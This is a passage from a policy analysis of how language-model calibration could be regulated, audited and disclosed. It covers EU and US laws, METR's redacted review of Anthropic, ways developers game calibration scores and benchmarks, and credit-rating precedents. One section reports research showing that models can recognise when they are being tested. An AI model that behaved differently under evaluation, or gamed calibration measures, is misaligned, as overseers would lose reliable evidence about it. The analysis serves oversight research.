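Adding models provides less new evidence than it might seem to, because models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between models' errors on the later questions.

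### From world events to medicine, law and code

A bank backtests the forecasts it uses to manage its trading, but forecasting tests for language models can cover events unrelated to a model's use, such as basketball results for a model used in a hospital. Sports made up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena, although its main findings held when the researchers balanced the topics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) questions the relevance of other live tests, which include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings.

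Forecasting also involves a different kind of uncertainty from recalling facts. Nobody knows who will win next year's championship, but a good forecaster can start from how often similar teams have won. The correct dose of a drug is already in a reference book, so the uncertainty is about whether the model's answer matches it. A model could be good at estimating frequencies and still assign high confidence to a court case it has invented.

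Performance does not transfer reliably even between kinds of forecast. Li and colleagues found that each model's best and worst topics differed. Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and Opus 4.6 had 0.229, while the two were almost equal on weather. The geopolitics result is only suggestive, because it rests on 34 questions and Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events were. Human crowds vary too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts generally matched outcomes but were biased in some of the areas that matter most. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other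 kinds, such as how a given election result would affect the stock market.

Calibration may partly transfer, since the training that Damani and colleagues tested also helped somewhat on unfamiliar tasks. A developer could get closer to professional use by asking for forecasts within each field, such as whether an appeal will succeed, whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, or whether a software change will cause a fault within a month. Real events would still determine the answers, but collecting them would require access to court, hospital or company records. These outcomes would also test only part of the work, since a patient can recover after bad advice and a well-argued appeal can fail.

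## What AI laws and outside reviews ask of frontier developers

Laws in the European Union and California require frontier developers to assess their models and publish some of the results, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. These duties mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer can meet them without checking whether the answers its model gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But several provisions nearly cover calibration, and regulators could extend some of them without new legislation.

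### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest accuracy rules apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and requires providers to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also help customers interpret the system's output and use it properly.

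Suppose a company sells a bank a system that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The company truthfully declares that the system classifies 91% of applicants correctly, but only 85% of the applicants given a 95% chance repay. A loan officer who takes the 95% literally will lend on the wrong terms. A supervisor could reasonably argue that Article 13 covers calibration whenever the output is a probability, because nobody can interpret a probability without knowing how often such predictions come true. The company could answer that Article 15 requires it to declare accuracy, and that it has done so.

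Technical standards could settle the argument. The European Commission has asked the EU's standards bodies to write standards for these articles, and under the law, a provider who follows an adopted standard is presumed to comply. If the standard on accuracy listed calibration error for systems that output probabilities, most providers would report it. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. For uses such as lending and hiring, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

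These two articles usually don't apply to a frontier developer, because the duties fall on whoever turns its model into a high-risk system. That company must declare the system's accuracy even though it can examine the underlying model only from outside. Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires the model's developer to give such companies enough information to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". Known overconfidence is a limitation, but the annex that sets the minimum contents of that information lists items such as intended tasks, file formats and the licence, and leaves out test results.

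Article 55 adds a duty to evaluate models that pose systemic risk. Most leading developers follow it through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories, and reports that Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance in another way. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

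The Code's evaluations cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Calibration matters to these evaluations only when it affects one of those risks, and good calibration can make a model riskier. An attacker gains more from a model that accurately indicates which steps in its instructions it is unsure about than from one that is equally confident about every step.

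The Code's rules on access are more useful for calibration than its list of risks. A signatory should generally engage independent outside evaluators for a new model, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Those evaluators may need the model's logits, the raw scores from which software computes token probabilities, and the Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. With this access, they would have the logits that many commercial interfaces restrict and enough time to test the model on questions with known answers, though the Code provides it for assessing the four risks.

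The Code also requires signatories to keep their risk staff independent and, in Kodama and Chen's paraphrase, "incentivized to correctly estimate risk". A developer could create this incentive by asking its risk staff for the probability that the next model will pass a given hacking test, then grading their forecasts with a proper scoring rule. A bonus that depended on an early release would instead encourage staff to underestimate risk.

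### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must follow the framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore covers calibration if a developer chooses to include it in its framework.

Developers have little reason to promise a specific limit on calibration error. A company that promised to keep its model's calibration error on biology questions below five points could be fined for a result of six, while one that promised only to "evaluate reliability" would risk almost nothing. US bank guidance also let each bank set its own error limits, but a supervisor could object to a limit that was too loose.

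New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, and it is equally unclear how calibration fits into either.

Incident-reporting rules could alert a regulator to overconfidence after it causes harm. If a chatbot confidently tells a patient to take the wrong dose and the patient dies, California's incident categories would not normally cover the case, because they concern loss of control, catastrophic risks, stolen model weights and models that deceive their developers. The EU Code sets a ten-day deadline for reporting a death and requires a root-cause analysis. Investigators could use that analysis to check whether the model had expressed any doubt, although one death would not show that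 the model was miscalibrated.

Illinois comes closest to requiring independent validation. Its SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could rerun a calibration test and compare the result with the published one, but only if the law or the developer's own framework required the test.

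Federal technical guidance describes the problem but sets no test for it. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards, published a profile of generative AI risks that uses the term "confabulation" for false content that a model states confidently. NIST's general AI risk framework recommends pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets and details of the method. Any NIST method for measuring calibration could have legal effects despite being voluntary. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, so they would at least have to explain what they had done with the method.

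### The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's outline

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text dates from 22 July, would create federal versions of many of these duties. Its requirements grow with the developer:

| Developer | Test of size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
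| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a framework and pay for an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The report on each model must include the results of catastrophic risk assessments, in a machine-readable format that makes claims easier to verify. A developer may not knowingly make false statements about the required subjects. The bill does not list calibration among those subjects, but adding it would take only one line.

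The compliance audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still do well. The licensed verifiers would also assess whether the framework was adequate. Each verifier would have to get the Commerce Department's approval for its benchmarks and metrics, and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified was found to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. That rule would give verifiers a reason to report faults, which a bank's model reviewers seem to have lacked in 2012.

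Under the bill's standard of acceptable risk, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely each is. If a model has expected benefits of $2 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model meets the standard. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage rises to $3 billion and the model no longer meets it.

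Experience will rarely show which figure was right, for the same reason that banks cannot verify very small default probabilities. If developers release 20 models without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent chance $p$ of causing one, the highest value of $p$ compatible with that record at 90% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.10, \qquad p \approx 10.9\%.$$

Twenty releases without a catastrophe therefore cannot distinguish a 1% risk per release from a 3% or even a 10% risk. Verifiers could test a developer's forecasts of more common events, such as which safety tests its next model will fail, but good calibration on those would be only indirect evidence about its forecasts of catastrophes.

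Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would be ample time to test calibration on questions with known answers, but a live forecasting test such as ForecastBench would produce only its first short-range results.

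### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic had by then let outside evaluators examine one of its estimates. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews with employees. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

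The evaluators saw much more than a customer can. METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes data on each stage of training, the computing power used, forecasts for a future model and test scores for internal models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

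Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence that METR could publish gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

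A 95% interval is a claim about calibration, since about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true value. METR's interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of method, so it is probably too narrow to reflect all of METR's uncertainty. The looser remark about 1.3 and 3 is more candid, but it has no probability attached, so nobody can check its calibration later.

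Employees' estimates of their own productivity illustrate why outside checks matter. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey had a small sample and poor framing of a kind that rarely produces calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%.

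#### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In its August public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant acceleration, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

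Brinsa compares that sentence with the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

If the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of being above two would be 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that figure, but the question would still be close. Readers of the public report learned only which side of the line the company had chosen. A language model that answers "no" when it internally assigns "yes" a 46% chance leaves out the same information.

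METR found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's review may not have caused the change, because Anthropic had already written that it might meet the threshold imminently.

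#### Redactions and independence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose where redactions affected its findings and did so in a table. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

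The company's reason is credible, since a description of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up their own. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's main conclusion, and the party under review decided what they could see. In the bank supervisors' terms, METR had the competence for effective challenge and a good deal of independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, but METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR was weakest on standing, because it could publish a critical verdict but had no power to change the August report or make Anthropic act on the findings. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

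The terms have varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report under older terms, and disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Before their review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to Syzov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the new terms give Anthropic no veto and let it redact only within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, although those examiners have a legal right to be there and METR depends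 on an invitation.

Calibration results would need far fewer redactions, since only the test questions have to stay secret. A table showing how often a model was right at each level of confidence gives competitors almost nothing they can use to train a better model.

### How deep an audit goes

An "audit" can mean a week with a company's documents or years of inspection, so a law that requires one has to specify which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

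The difference matters for calibration because a developer could pass a shallow audit with the wrong model. Suppose an auditor receives 5,000 answers with their confidence figures and recalculates the ECE. That would catch an arithmetic mistake, but it would not reveal that the developer had left out the worst 500 answers or tested a version that it never sold. To find those problems, the auditor would need its own questions and access to the version that customers use, and it would have to repeat the test after each update.

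METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic falls well short of the highest level, because the team relied on records the company supplied and on what its staff chose to tell them. Most calibration tests require less trust in the developer, because an auditor can collect the released model's answers itself.

### Free-speech limits on compelled disclosure

In the United States, a developer could challenge a disclosure requirement under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech by people and companies. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws supported this objection by directing the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information.

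The outcome would depend heavily on which test a court applied. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most rules judged under this test. For other restrictions on commercial speech, courts apply the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which the government must have a substantial interest and the rule must directly advance it without going further than necessary. If a court decides that the speech is not commercial, it may apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. That test requires a compelling interest and the narrowest possible rule.

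Two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California limit the reports a law can require from companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have required companies to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against requiring companies to write reports on whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Companies only had to give those reports to the state on request, so filing reports confidentially with a regulator does not remove the constitutional problem.

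By contrast, a challenge to an AI transparency law has so far failed. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one developer and a different kind of information, so it only modestly supports a calibration duty.

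A requirement to publish a calibration table probably has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than many existing duties. "Of the answers given at 90% confidence, 78% were right" is a fact about a product and takes no side in a political dispute. A required essay on how far the public should trust the model, or on its probability of causing a catastrophe, would look more like the opinions at issue in the two appeals cases.

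A developer could still dispute whether the number was "purely factual", because a small change to the prompt can greatly alter the measured error, as o3's results on simple mathematics showed. If the law specified a prompt that produced a high error, the developer could argue that the state was forcing it to publish a misleading description of its product. Letting developers publish further results and an explanation beside the official figure would weaken that argument. A government agency could also avoid most of the objection by testing the released models itself and publishing the results in its own name, because the developer would not have to say anything.

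## How a calibration test can be gamed

Two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 600 questions, of which it gets 540 right, and 40% on the other 400, of which it gets 160 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

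Model A has the lower ECE because B is five points too confident on 600 answers. But A's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. With the 75% threshold from the first section, where a mistake costs four times as much as a human review, A's user has to review all 1,000 answers. B's user reviews 400 and accepts 600, of which 60 are wrong, for a total cost equal to 640 reviews.

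The developer of B could get roughly A's score by discarding information. It would estimate the model's overall accuracy from similar questions and have the model state that figure every time. Even if the estimate were two points off, B's ECE would fall. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn of this weakness. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved more generally that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsens ECE or any of the other standard calibration measures they examined.

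The Brier score penalises this trick because it is a proper scoring rule, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that gets 10% of its answers right and always states 10% confidence scores 0.09, better than B. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small model trained on mathematics problems with the Brier score as its reward. It achieved a Brier score of 0.0009 and an ECE of 0.006, but solved only 0.13% of the problems. It had probably learned to give answers that were almost certain to be wrong and to state almost no confidence in them. Accuracy therefore has to appear beside any confidence score. But several figures rarely produce a single ranking, and each developer can advertise the figure that makes its model look best.

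### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated over time, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to randomise the forecasts, because otherwise an adversary who controlled the weather could make it sunny whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or higher and rainy whenever it was lower, and every group of forecasts would be wrong by at least 50 points.

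Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, present the proof as a game between a forecaster and an adversary. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy, including any probabilities in it, could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of values, and be nearly calibrated. According to the minimax theorem, when one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, neither benefits from knowing the other's strategy in advance. Some randomised strategy must therefore work just as well for a forecaster who doesn't know the adversary's strategy.

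One such strategy works by correcting past errors. Suppose it has rained on five too many of the days with a 30% forecast and five too few of the days with a 40% forecast. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 40% for tomorrow. If it rains, the error grows if the forecast was 30% and shrinks if it was 40%. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. These effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors stay small relative to the growing number of days. Using finer steps between forecasts makes them smaller still.

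This works only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making later forecasts, because it has to know which records need correcting. A model taking Humanity's Last Exam gets no feedback, so the theorem does not apply to that test. Stating the same confidence every time still works there, since it requires only an estimate of overall accuracy. A system in a live forecasting test gets feedback if it can see how earlier questions turned out, and a developer gets feedback if it can retake a test after seeing its score.

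In theory, the problem remains even with stricter tests, such as checking calibration separately on odd and even days or on days that follow rain. The 2011 survey describes a proof by Alvaro Sandroni that covers every test with two reasonable properties: it gives a result after a finite number of outcomes, and it almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can pass any such test just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of the possible tests.

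*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) found that tests which ignorant forecasters cannot pass do exist, but that they must use what a forecaster would predict given data that have not yet arrived. Software can supply such predictions more easily than a human expert can, since a tester can run it on invented histories. Foster and Vohra also describe a test that compares several forecasters, checking whether each is calibrated given what the others predicted. An ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass it.

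Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, can rank forecasters on the same questions, but they cannot show that any one forecaster is good, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. A Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better, would be excellent for daily movements in share prices and terrible for sunrises. A regulator therefore has more reason to test several models on the same questions than to set one Brier score as the pass mark for every test.

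### When honesty lowers the score

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the real probabilities gets the best or nearly the best expected score by reporting them. They found that existing calibration measures were far from truthful. In their example, three events repeat in order: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens, and one that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 rounds of these three events, the share of heads is typically about four points from 50%, which gives an ECE of about 1.3 points.

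A dishonest forecaster can reduce the ECE to zero. After heads, it says 50% for the event that it knows will not happen. After tails, it says 50% for the event that it knows will happen. Each round then adds one success and one failure to the 50% group, so exactly half of the events in that group happen. The lie shows up in the Brier score, which doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

That trick also requires feedback. For a single test with hidden answers, Hartline and colleagues designed the first perfectly truthful calibration measure. For each possible cut-off, it divides the forecasts into those below and those above. It adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the results over all cut-offs. Model A scores 0 on this measure and B scores 0.0009 because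 it is overconfident, so A still does better. A truthful measure removes the reward for misreporting, but it still shows little about whether a model's confidence is useful.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, Haghtalab and colleagues propose scoring a random subset of the forecasts, so that the forecaster cannot know which past errors to balance. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) that no measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can completely remove the incentive to misreport in this setting. They also constructed measures that make the possible gain from misreporting negligible over a long series of forecasts. These measures are harder to explain to the public, because a customer will learn less from a score of 0.0009 than from "78% right at 90% confidence".

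### Choosing the questions and the prompt

Developers can improve their scores without this mathematics. In the documented cases, AI companies selected favourable results for other kinds of score, and developers have had little reason to game calibration because little depends on it. A legal duty would give them a reason, much as capital rules gave banks a reason to report low VaR and PD estimates.

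The easiest way for a developer to game a calibration test is to choose easy questions. A model that always states 95% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2 points if it answers 93% of the questions correctly, and 45 points if it answers half correctly. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. An outside body could prevent this by choosing questions of varied difficulty, and publishing accuracy beside the ECE would reveal an easy test. But somebody has to pay for the questions, and a common set will resemble some customers' work more than others'.

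A developer can also choose how the prompt asks for confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven ways of asking, using different scales and words such as "probability" or "certainty". Stated confidence varied more with this wording than with the wording of the request for an answer. *Look It Up* (2025) is more reassuring. On 100 questions, the confidence that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet each stated under one wording had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the confidence they stated under another. However, correlation does not detect a change in level. If one wording added ten points to every figure, the correlation would be perfect, but the ECE could change by ten points.

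A developer can get a better calibration score by trying many prompts and reporting the best result, even if no prompt is really better than the others. If chance gives each measured calibration error a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 equally good prompts will look almost two points better than it is. A regulator can remove this advantage by fixing the prompt in advance or by rerunning the chosen prompt on new questions, though rerunning adds to the cost.

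Standardizing only the formula for calibration error would do little to prevent gaming. When Kim and Kang changed the text before an answer, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated confidence and token probabilities shifted by 0.287 on average. Switching between methods of estimating calibration error shifted it by at most 0.027.

### Tuning confidence to the benchmark

A developer can train a model's confidence on questions like those in the test, but much of the improvement in calibration may be lost on other questions. Damani and colleagues trained separate models to judge answers, and one had an expected calibration error of 0.09 on questions like those it was trained on but 0.33 on other tasks. The researchers weren't trying to cheat, so a test result can overstate calibration even when the developer acts in good faith.

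The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies collect the prompts their models answer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the Arena itself.

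A secret question is safest the first time a tester uses it, so keeping a test secure means writing new questions, which is expensive. Replacing questions also makes results harder to compare over time, unless the tester runs older models on the new questions too.

### Declining the hard questions

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers on a 1,000-question test. It gets 540 of the 600 easy questions right but only 200 of the 400 hard ones, so its accuracy is 74% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 16 points. If it declines the hard questions, its ECE falls to zero.

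Saying "I don't know" could be a real improvement, because it serves customers better than an overconfident guess. But a model that answered only ten questions could also have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Answers can also drop out of the calculation by accident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that scoring software sometimes could not read the confidence a model had written.

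Reporting accuracy, abstention and calibration together shows the trade-off. In this example, the model's ECE falls from 16 points to zero, but it answers only 60% of the questions, and its right answers fall from 74% of all questions to 54%. Readers must decide how much a refusal matters to them. A tester could also repeat the test with refusals forbidden, which would reveal overconfidence on the hard questions, but customers may never see the model behave that way.

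### Testing many versions and selling another

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best result. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

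LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores did not meaningfully differ, because their margins of error overlapped, but a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the better of two identical copies will score about six points too high on average. LMArena estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. The two sides disagreed more about the size of the advantage than about whether it exists. Both had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

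Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that differed from the one it released. The entry ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and users noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

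Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address part of the problem. A developer that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Scores from private testing remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. But developers can still test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would expose selective reporting, but it could discourage developers from submitting unfinished models to outside tests.

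Outsiders can avoid most of these problems in calibration tests by testing the released model through the ordinary commercial interface. They should use accounts that the developer cannot identify as a tester's, and repeat the test after updates. The main drawback is that customers will already be using the model when the results appear. A regulator that wants results before release could accept a test of the developer's final version, then check the results with a shorter test after release.

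### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. The models distinguished them with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, this shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they think about testing unprompted or change their answers because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that a model's ability to recognise tests can differ substantially from its tendency to behave differently in them.

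Calibration tests are probably easy for a model to recognise, because few customers ask a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage. Even without any intent to deceive, a model trained to state accurate percentages when asked may do better on these tests while its ordinary answers sound as certain as before.

A tester could instead place questions with known answers in realistic conversations, without asking the model for a probability, and compare how strongly it hedges with how often it is right. Realistic conversations are expensive to write, and using real ones raises privacy concerns. The tester also has to decide what probability a phrase such as "I think" represents. *EvalDetectBench* can help the tester choose conversations, because it also measures how easily models recognise a particular set of questions as a test.

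## What disclosed performance figures have changed for their readers

Even a calibration figure that nobody has gamed is useful only if it changes a reader's decision. For example, a company might use the 75% threshold from the first section because a mistake costs it four times as much as a human review, and so accept 1,000 answers that the model gave at 80% confidence. If a published table shows that such answers are right 70% of the time, the company should review them all, which lowers its expected cost from the equivalent of 1,200 reviews to 1,000. If the table shows 77%, the company should keep accepting them, so the disclosure doesn't change its decision.

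Among other readers, a chatbot user can look up the answer elsewhere, a regulator can demand a correction, and an insurer can raise a premium. A developer that expects to be compared with competitors can improve its model before anyone sees the figure. Too few developers publish calibration results for anyone to study these effects directly, but rating agencies, banks and makers of hospital software have all had to publish comparable figures.

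### Default tables for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, like AI developers, sell judgements that many customers use for different purposes. Agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish statistics on how their past ratings turned out, in an exhibit to *Form NRSRO*. The SEC amended the instructions for that exhibit in 2014. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) collects rating records from the agencies and publishes statistics on defaults and rating changes in a central database.

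Each row of a transition table covers the borrowers that had a given rating at the start of a period. The columns give the share that ended the period with each rating, defaulted, repaid their debt or had their rating withdrawn. CI Ratings' *Rating Transitions and Default Rates, 2024* (2025) describes such tables as a record of how borrowers' credit quality evolves. Egan-Jones' *Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025) covers periods of one, three and ten years. In its first table, for financial institutions, 84.2% of the 139 ratings that began at A also ended at A.

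These tables are more useful for checking resolution than calibration. A reader can check whether BB borrowers default more often than A borrowers, but agencies generally do not state a default probability for each rating that could be compared with the outcome. The top grades can also contain very few borrowers. One table for financial institutions in JCR's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) has seven AAA ratings and four AA+ ratings, none of which changed. If defaults are independent, zero defaults among seven borrowers is consistent, at 90% confidence, with a default rate as high as 28%.

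The long track records that credit rating agencies published did not protect investors before 2008. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies' good record with company bonds was weak evidence that they could rate pools of mortgages that all depended on house prices, and the newer types of mortgage security had existed mainly while prices were rising. A good calibration record on exam questions could similarly mislead a customer who uses the model for a new kind of work.

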